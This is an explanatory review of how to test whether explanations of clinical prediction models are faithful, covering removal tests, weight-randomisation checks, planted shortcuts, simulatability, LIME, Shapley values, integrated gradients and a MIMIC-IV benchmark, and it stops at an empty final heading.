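# Faithfulness and interactive refinement of explanations for clinical prediction models

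## What a faithful explanation of a clinical prediction model is

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate what is wrong with the patient now or what will happen later. The simplest models fit on a card. CURB-65, which doctors use for pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, a blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 a minute or more, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A higher score means a higher risk of death. Suppose a 72-year-old woman with pneumonia is newly confused, breathes 32 times a minute, and has a urea of 9 mmol/L and normal blood pressure. She scores 4 out of 5, and the rules on the card fully explain why.

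Suppose that her hospital also runs a neural network over her full record, with its hundreds of laboratory values, vital signs and time stamps, and that the network puts her risk of needing intensive care in the next two days at 0.80. (The network and all the numbers given for it are imaginary.) The network is opaque because nobody could follow the arithmetic from her record to the 0.80, even with every weight printed out. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) repeats Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from company or state secrecy, from the reader's lack of training, and from the complexity of the algorithm. Publishing a model's code removes the first kind of opacity, but this network has the third kind.

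Opacity can matter even when a model performs well. Hildt describes a neural network that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it was faster and had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers. In a randomised trial, though, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who did not. They seem to have mostly disregarded the alerts, which came without reasons. Reasons might have helped, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers behaved as they did, and the large number of false alerts could also explain their behaviour.

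One way to supply reasons for a prediction is to build an inherently interpretable model, such as a points score, a small decision tree or a logistic regression, whose own structure is the explanation. The other is to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward. Another of Hildt's cases shows the risk of post-hoc explanation. Researchers trained three neural networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%, and then applied LIME, a method that fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs around a single case. LIME picked out partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may really have used different regions, or LIME may have misdescribed one or more of them, and we can't tell which from the highlighted scans alone.

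The claim that a model is inherently interpretable also has to be verified, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, the weights that many language networks use to combine information from different words. Researchers once read those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading. Verifying the claim takes a minute of addition for CURB-65, but would take longer for a tree with several hundred branches.

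### Faithfulness, plausibility and the disease itself

A post-hoc method might cite three features to explain the woman's prediction of 0.80: her breathing rate, her blood lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen), and the hour when staff ordered the lactate test (3 a.m.).

An explanation is faithful if the three features it lists actually determined the network's output, and plausible if it convinces the woman's doctor. Whether the list is true of her pneumonia is a third question. People often confuse these questions, and the 3 a.m. entry shows how they differ. Staff order blood tests in the middle of the night when a patient worries them, so in past records the hour predicts trouble. The hour is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without any proper clinical bearing on it. An explanation that lists the hour may be faithful, even though the doctor will find it silly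 and the hour had no effect on the woman's lungs. Replacing the hour with her urea makes the list clinically sensible but may make it false about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then writes a justification for each of a model's decisions. The justifications will sound right because the generator was trained to imitate those people, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone will act on it, such as a judge who believes that an explanation shows how a model predicted reoffending.

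Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people judge faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its predictions.

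An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings found in published applied papers, including the belief that a feature with a larger attribution (its numerical share in a prediction) is more important for "the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports that conclusion without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. A causal reading needs a separate causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which in the world. For the woman with pneumonia, the mistake would be to read "lactate raised the predicted risk" as "treat the lactate and she will be safer". *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026), an editorial on fifteen recent papers, makes the same point. It treats a model's accuracy,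 an explanation's physiological plausibility, its faithfulness, the user's comprehension and the patient's benefit as different properties that each need their own evidence.

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) describes a dispute over how much causal truth medicine should demand. Alex London holds that medicine often works well from associations that trials have confirmed, without a robust causal model, and that accuracy should come before rationales. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig reply that a medical explanation should state a causal hypothesis that someone could test and refute. Mattioli and Pelillo hold that the answer depends on the task. An attribution may be enough for communicating a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs more. Faithfulness is a separate matter because it concerns only the model. If the model learned nonsense,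 a faithful explanation will show that nonsense, which is useful to a doctor deciding whether to use the model.

### Testing by removal

If people can't judge faithfulness by looking, they need experiments on the model. The commonest experiment takes away the features that the explanation cites and checks whether the output moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for models that read text, give the two standard formulas. Write m(x) for the model's predicted probability on the full input x, and r for the cited features:

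comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency gap = m(x) − m(r alone)

For the woman with pneumonia, m(x) is 0.80. Without the three cited features, the network returns 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. With only those three features, it returns 0.74, so the sufficiency gap is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap, as this one does. An explanation that cited her entire record would also do well on both measures, so comparisons have to keep the number of cited features fixed. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn, average the results, and compare them with those for a random ranking.

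One of their tasks is medical, and its results show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The model reads the report of a clinical trial and decides whether the treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. Attention weights agreed fairly well with the evidence that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a random ranking scored 0.014. But the comprehensiveness of the attention weights was −0.002, no better than the random ranking's −0.001. Explanations from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each word, had almost no agreement with the annotators (0.016) and a comprehensiveness of 0.046. That is still small, and the model was weak at the task, so the exact values are not strong evidence. Even so, judging the explanations by human agreement would have clearly favored attention.

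The weakness of removing a variable is that another value has to replace it. Setting the woman's breathing rate to zero gives the network a conscious patient who is not breathing. Blanking out the hour of the test leaves a lactate result that nobody ordered. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that a variable in a table, unlike a word in a text, can never take a meaningless value, so they average the output over the values that the patient's other variables make likely. This is more sensible than using zero, but it depends on a second statistical model being right.

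*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that a model never learned anything about inputs such as impossible patients, so its output for them depends a lot on accidents like the random numbers that started its training. The paper grants that, for one fixed model, replacing the features did cause the drop. But a doctor who reads "lactate mattered" expects to hear about something the model learned from patients. The paper proposes including inputs with random parts removed in the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. This is a good fix for a developer, but a hospital that has already bought its network would have to retrain it, and would then be testing a different one. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes an option that leaves the model alone and removes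 small random portions of the cited features, so that the altered inputs stay closer to real ones.

Removal scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents methods for optimising them directly, so a vendor's own sufficiency score is weak evidence unless someone else can rerun the test.

### Testing by randomising the weights

Another test keeps the patient's data fixed and changes the model. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. For real networks, testers randomise all layers at once, in a cascade from one end to the other, or one layer at a time, and compare the heat maps (coloured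 overlays on the regions of an image) before and after. If a method produces the same map for the trained and randomised networks, it is probably highlighting edges in the image.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods in that original work fully passed. It also notes that, for some methods, the maps from before and after differed on a numerical measure but looked almost the same, so the result depended on how the maps were compared.

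It depends on the pictures as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that in a standard image of one centred digit, a random network may well highlight the digit, and the digit is also the right answer for the trained network. The two maps then match even if the method is sound. In their terms the choice of task confounds the comparison, and the fair quantity averages over tasks t, including artificial ones:

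Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for image x from the model trained on task t, and M′ is the untrained network. They built tasks where the right answer was not simply "the object". In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, it received two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that had failed the original test, passed with these tasks, as did the plain gradient.

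So a method may fail the test because of the task. Passing also proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the available methods.

### Testing with a planted cause

An explanation of an ordinary model is hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this by modifying the dataset so that the true attribution was known in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with medical images. They added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all pre-pubertal children in a training set and trained a network to estimate bone age. To check whether the network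 relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays of other patients and measured how often the answer changed to "pre-pubertal". They classed a network as reliant on the tag if more than 85% of its answers changed, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

Attribution methods could reveal the tag when a tester already suspected it and looked at an X-ray that carried it. On X-rays without the tag, which a person who suspects nothing would mostly inspect, the maps could not conclusively distinguish a network that relied on the tag from a normal one. A blurred background was harder to detect than a tag. The methods also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people and asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No method helped participants find a planted signal unless they had been warned that there might be one.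 Even then, only one method helped, and only for signals visible to the eye. That method measures how much the model depends on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. Using an information-theoretic measure, it finds that post-hoc explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts. Both results can hold, because a radiologist may not notice a shortcut that is statistically detectable across many heat maps.

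Planted causes are a limited test because they are simple. A pasted tag sits in one place and flips the answer by itself, whereas the hour of a blood test works in combination with hundreds of other variables. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole environment synthetic. It acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real data, but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment. That seems about right, since missing a planted tag is a reason to doubt a method, but finding one is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

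### Testing by prediction

An explanation that describes what drives a model should help someone predict the model's output. In a forward test, an observer studies some explained cases and then predicts the output on new ones. In a counterfactual test, the observer sees one case with its explanation and predicts the output after the case is changed, for example the network's output for the same woman with a normal lactate. Both tests compare the observer's predictions with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so they avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring how well users do at their own task.

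Hase and Bansal ran both versions with 32 undergraduates and five explanation methods, on film reviews and on census records. They measured each student's accuracy before and after the explanations, and balanced the cases so that guessing the true label would not help. Most methods had little effect on accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 points from a baseline of 71%, and explanations that compared a case with a prototype raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual test. The students' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them. For example, they rated a composite of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

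An explanation can help an observer predict a model's output just by giving the answer away, as "because she is at high risk" does. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this by grouping cases according to whether an observer can guess the output from the explanation alone. It then averages across the groups how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use other language models as the observers and scale the gain by the room for improvement:

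normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is the 9-point improvement divided by the 30% they had missed, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37% across 18 language models that explained their own answers, on data that included heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. The average gain does not show that 5 to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For their tests, they used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, because an earlier technique that edits one concept at a time had produced medically inconsistent breast cancer cases.

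In this test, the same explanation can look faithful to one observer and unfaithful to another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training models to explain themselves produced explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones. A score obtained with students may therefore not carry over to intensive-care consultants.

All four tests are imperfect, so they can't certify that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would say that no test could, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore depart from it on some inputs. They propose judging instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or group of patients. The imaginary network's explanations might be faithful enough for elderly patients with pneumonia but not for transplant recipients, and a hospital could use them within that limit.

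### What a clinician can change

A doctor who dislikes the 3 a.m. entry has three things she can change.

The doctor can ask a different question, such as what the risk would be if staff had ordered the test at noon. The same network, unchanged, then computes a new risk from the altered input. This teaches her something about the model, provided a patient with the altered data could exist.

Someone can change the explanation by replacing the hour with urea in the display, or by training the explanation method on lists that doctors prefer.

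Or she can have the model changed, for instance by retraining it without the hour.

The last two may put exactly the same list on the screen. The removal test tells them apart, again with invented numbers:

| | Cited features | Risk | Without them | With only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | breathing rate, lactate, hour of test | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
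| Explanation edited | breathing rate, lactate, urea | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Model retrained | breathing rate, lactate, urea | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The doctor prefers the edited explanation, but it is less faithful because it omits the hour of the test, which the network still uses. That is why the risk stays at 0.62 when the listed features are removed. An equally sick man tested at noon will get a lower score, and the display won't show his doctor why. The original explanation included the hour, which at least gave the doctor a reason to distrust the model.

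Rewording an explanation in plainer language can leave it just as faithful, and if the doctor's complaint exposes a real error in the explanation method, fixing that error makes the explanation more faithful. Editing makes it less faithful when the goal is her approval and nobody checks the result against the model. Retraining the network without the hour may make its predictions worse, because the hour carried information about how worried the staff were. The new network's explanations also need testing from scratch.

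### What the rules ask

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets conditions that include letting the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation. For this review, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, according to a summary by the law firm Frier Levitt. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that are based on certain listed high-risk systems and that seriously and adversely affect people. Those people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but an explanation that is clear and meaningful to its reader can still be wrong about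 the model.

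## Feature scores for intensive-care risk models

Risk models for intensive care and surgery mostly take rows of numbers as input, such as blood results, vital signs and drug doses. The usual explanation of a prediction is an attribution, which gives each number a score. An early system that used attributions was Prescience, which was meant to warn anaesthetists that a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe how they built it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), and a journal version followed in 2018.

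Prescience was developed and tested on the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. At any minute of an operation, it estimated the risk that oxygen saturation would drop to 92% or lower within the next five minutes. It used 3,905 features drawn from monitors, ventilators, drug charts and notes. The model added up the outputs of 1,242 small decision trees, so it was opaque even though each tree was simple.

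In the paper's example, the anaesthetist saw that the patient's odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times normal. The display split this into a high body mass index (×1.9), small breaths (×1.4), a normal pulse (×0.75) and everything else (×1.2), which multiply to 2.4. This split is attractive because she can change the size of the breaths during surgery, though not the patient's weight. However, the scores alone don't show that bigger breaths would help.

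To test the system, Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists and asked them to estimate the risk of a coming drop in oxygen. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's help on about half of the cases. The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case with a coming drop gets a higher risk estimate than a case without one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

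| AUC | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly helped the anaesthetists, but nobody in the study saw the risk number without the reasons, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed, if anything. The last column shows that when anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, so the reasons did not help them catch its mistakes often enough to beat it. The paper's best-known claim, that doctors could anticipate 30% of these events instead of 15%, is an extrapolation that assumes the 15% figure. The team still planned to refine the system before anyone used it in operating rooms, according to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system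 for predicting complications during surgery* (2018).

To check whether the scores were faithful, the team replaced one group of features with values from other patients, measured how much the output changed, and compared that change with the score. The two agreed well for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and inspired oxygen (R² = 0.81). This is evidence that the scores are faithful, but some of the agreement comes from the method, because the scores were calculated using the same kind of replacement.

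The scores also showed that, before an operation began, the model's predictions depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in, presumably because one was a major trauma centre. This information is useless for predicting risk at any other hospital, although it helps at those two. A second weakness is harder to see in a list of scores. The records came from operations where anaesthetists were already intervening, so Prescience predicted what would happen under usual care, and a low predicted risk could mean that anaesthetists normally treat patients like this one.

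### LIME

An imaginary intensive-care model has two inputs, blood lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). For one patient, the predicted risk is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with creatinine alone and 0.50 with both. An attribution has to divide the rise from 0.10 to 0.50 between the two inputs.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this in four steps:

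1. Turn the patient into a row of switches, one for each feature, all of them on.
2. Switch off random sets of features to make many variants of the patient, and run the opaque model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks as it gets less like the real patient.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

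L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the opaque model, z is a variant and z′ is its row of switches. D(x, z) is the distance between the variant and the patient x, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ω penalises complexity, for example by forbidding more than ten features.

With two features there are four variants. Suppose the weight halves for each feature switched off, so that the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best linear fit is then 0.056 + 0.267 for lactate + 0.167 for creatinine. This adds up to 0.49 rather than the model's 0.50, because lactate and creatinine together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear model can't represent that. If the weight instead falls tenfold for each missing feature, the scores become 0.29 for lactate and 0.19 for creatinine. The scores differ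 even though the patient and the opaque model are the same, and neither determines which weights are right.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They promise only local fidelity, meaning that the simple model should match the opaque one near this patient, and they warn that even this can fail if the opaque model is very non-linear there. They suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user, which would be good practice for hospitals. They also support using such methods with a medical example, a dataset in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis. A list of feature scores would show the model's reliance on that number, which accuracy figures would not reveal.

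For real models, LIME can't try every combination of switches, so it samples them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A hospital can check how much the sampling matters by running LIME twice on the same patient with different random seeds and comparing the explanations.

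### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. When his method is used to explain a prediction, the features are the players and the change in predicted risk is the winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the risk, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

For the imaginary patient there are two orders. If lactate arrives first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If it arrives after creatinine, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50, a change of 0.30. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Creatinine adds 0.10 when it arrives first and 0.20 when it arrives second, so it gets 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, exactly the rise that needed explaining. The general formula for feature i among M features is

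φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's risk when it knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME, Shapley values and several other methods into one framework, which they called SHAP. All of these methods explain a prediction as a starting value plus one score for each feature. The paper then shows that only the Shapley values have all of the following properties:

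- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

LIME's usual weights break at least one of these, as the total of 0.49 showed. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that fix this. They are infinite for the patient with all features included and for the patient with none, which forces the linear fit through 0.50 and 0.10. For the imaginary patient, the fit then gives scores of exactly 0.25 and 0.15. This version, Kernel SHAP, works on any model that someone can query, but it still needs sampling because 20 features make more than a million combinations. Prescience reduced the computation by grouping related features and filling in omitted ones from 20 typical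 records instead of the whole dataset. It produced its scores in under five seconds.

SHAP is now the standard choice in clinical research. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for researchers, write that people often consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. They warn that its scores can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. Their claim that SHAP assumes features contribute independently is misleading. In the example, lactate and creatinine did not contribute independently, and the Shapley values split their joint effect between them. The independence assumption applies instead to the calculation of the four risks.

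### Integrated gradients and attention

With a neural network, software can score features more quickly by computing the gradient of the predicted risk with respect to each input. But the gradient at the patient's own values is a poor explanation. Suppose the predicted risk rises with lactate up to some level and then stays flat. For a patient far above that level, a small change in lactate doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient for lactate is zero, even though lactate is the whole reason the risk is high.

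Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by starting from a baseline input, moving in a straight line to the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way. For input x, baseline x′ and network F, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In practice a computer takes somewhere between 20 and 300 steps and averages.

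To apply this to the imaginary patient, let L and C run from 0 (baseline) to 1 (the patient's lactate and creatinine), and let the risk be 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10C + 0.10LC. This formula reproduces the four risks. At a point α along the line, the gradient is 0.20 + 0.10α for lactate, which averages 0.25, and 0.10 + 0.10α for creatinine, which averages 0.15. These averages match the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores to the same features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The first input is smaller all along the straight line between those points, so integrated gradients give it all of the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede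 that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. A doctor who sees two different lists of scores for the same prediction therefore can't infer that one of them is wrong.

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients come with a uniqueness proof. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs, including three from 2025, fix the type of method and the path in advance. They also do not specify the baseline input. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, where the network's output is close to zero. No patient can serve as a similarly neutral baseline, since a lactate of zero is impossible and an average intensive-care patient is already very ill. A display should state which baseline it uses, because the choice determines whether the scores explain why a patient is at more risk than a healthy person or than the average patient on the ward.

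Another approach works only on networks with attention layers. Attention weights alone are an unreliable explanation, but Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed in 2021 to combine each weight with its gradient and aggregate the results over the network's layers. An event in the record then scores highly only if the network attended to it and the output depended on that attention. This method takes far less computation than the alternatives.

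### What it means for a feature to be absent

The example assumed that a model can calculate risk with lactate alone. Most models can't run with creatinine missing, so a value has to be supplied, and there are two ways to choose it.

Suppose a model uses only lactate, and creatinine tracks lactate perfectly in the hospital's data. The average risk is 0.10, and this patient's is 0.50. What is the risk when only creatinine is known?

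Under the interventional definition, the method holds creatinine at the patient's value and draws lactate from the whole population, ignoring the link between them. The model does not use creatinine, so the average output stays at 0.10. Creatinine adds nothing whether it is added before or after lactate, so its score is 0 and lactate's is 0.40.

Under the observational definition, the method draws lactate values only from patients with the same creatinine as this patient. Because the two vary together, those patients all have this patient's lactate too, and the output is 0.50. Creatinine therefore adds 0.40 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. The same holds for lactate, so each feature gets the average, 0.20.

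In the notation of Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, the two definitions are

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]

observational: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]

where E is an average and "do" means setting the features in S by hand, which breaks their links with the rest. The original SHAP paper defined its values observationally and then assumed independent features to make them computable, which in effect produces the interventional ones. Many people who use SHAP have therefore read one definition and computed the other.

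Critics object that observational values give credit to features the model never uses. Chen and colleagues showed this with a linear model trained to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The interventional score for body mass index was zero, but the observational score was not, because body mass index correlates with waist size and the other inputs. Adding body mass index to the features to be explained, without changing the model, also lowered the scores of the features the model did use.

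Critics object that computing interventional values, like running removal tests, involves testing the model on impossible patients. A test patient might combine one person's lactate with the creatinine of someone with very different kidney function. A linear model handles such a patient the same way as any other, but a neural network may not.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a bank explaining why its model refused a loan, they want scores that are "true to the model". They ranked loan applicants' features both ways, reset the top features to average values, and found that the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. That result is close to guaranteed, since for a linear model the interventional score is

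φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output moves when someone resets the feature. For a biologist looking for genes that matter in leukaemia, they want scores that are "true to the data". They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational scores recovered more of the 40. But interventional scores also improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. The biologist could get a better list by changing the explanation or by changing the model.

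For a doctor asking what determined a patient's risk score, the interventional definition fits better, and Chen and colleagues agree that it suits most attempts to explain a model. In the invented example, a doctor who saw creatinine with half of the credit might think it didn't belong in the model and ask the vendor to remove it. Removing it would change no predictions, because the model never used it. But the interventional definition gives creatinine a zero, which might lead a doctor to conclude that the risk score ignores kidney function, when in that hospital the score rises and falls with creatinine in every patient.

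Observational scores can be useful in audits. If a hospital has deliberately left ethnicity out of a model, a large observational score for ethnicity would be a warning that other features stand in for it, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also reveal this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two definitions a source of controversy, and other researchers have proposed causal versions of Shapley values that replace both.

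### A benchmark on hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (March 2026) compared these methods on MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible collection of electronic health records. The tasks were predicting death (137,778 patients), length of stay (220,853 samples) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes (179,945 samples). They trained three networks for each task, giving nine pairs of model and task: StageNet, which reads a patient's record in sequence; a Transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

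They tested six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient-weighted attention, DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT resembles integrated gradients but takes a single large step from the baseline. This takes little computation but can produce different feature scores for two networks that compute the same function. GIM adjusts the gradients to account for how one part of an attention network can compensate when another part loses its input. They also tested randomly assigned scores for comparison.

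The measure combined the two removal tests as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency gap). An explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a gap of 0.06 would score 0.42. The team applied it to about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because SHAP and LIME were too slow for more. Each cell below gives the number of pairs in which the method on the left beat the method at the top. Each comparison appears once, and the method at the top won the remaining pairs. Gradient-weighted attention has only six pairs because StageNet has no attention layer of the required kind.

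| Wins for | Integrated gradients | SHAP | GIM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| SHAP | | | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| GIM | | | | 5/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| LIME | | | | | | 6/9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores in three of nine pairs, and GIM lost in two (last column). Integrated gradients, SHAP and gradient-weighted attention never lost to random scores. If the pairs were independent, a method no better than random would win six or more of nine about a quarter of the time, so the table is little evidence that LIME or DeepLIFT scores reflected anything about these models.

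The ranking of the top two methods is less certain, because gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in only four of six pairs, which could easily be luck. Fan and colleagues attribute gradient-weighted attention's weak result to the length-of-stay Transformer, which trained badly and was right only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet. That model can explain at most one of the two losses.

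The methods differed more clearly in speed. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The paper calls SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible and recommends against using them on deep clinical models. This is too strong for bedside use, because 300 hours works out to about eight seconds per patient, and a doctor looking at one patient can wait that long. The objection does hold for an audit of every patient, or for scores that refresh each minute across a large hospital.

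Another advantage of SHAP and LIME, which the benchmark did not measure, is that they need only the model's outputs. Integrated gradients and attention methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital that bought its model may not have.

The results have several limitations. The benchmark relies only on removal tests, so the doubts about impossible patients apply to it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because no such test they could think of separated a bad explanation from a bad model or from an artefact of altering the data. The win counts ignore the size of each win, and the nine pairs share the same records. LIME ran with only 200 variants per patient, against 5,000 in its inventors' timing example, and fewer variants mean noisier scores. The ketoacidosis models were also poor at finding the rare cases, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases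 and false alarms) between 0.06 and 0.17, so even a faithful explanation of them would be of little use.

Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention to a model to explain it better, which would mean a hospital replacing the model it uses. They report that adding attention does not harm performance. That looks right for predicting death, where StageAttn had an F1 score of 0.61 and StageNet had 0.62. For ketoacidosis, the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06, though another measure of accuracy barely changed.

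### Disagreement between equally good models

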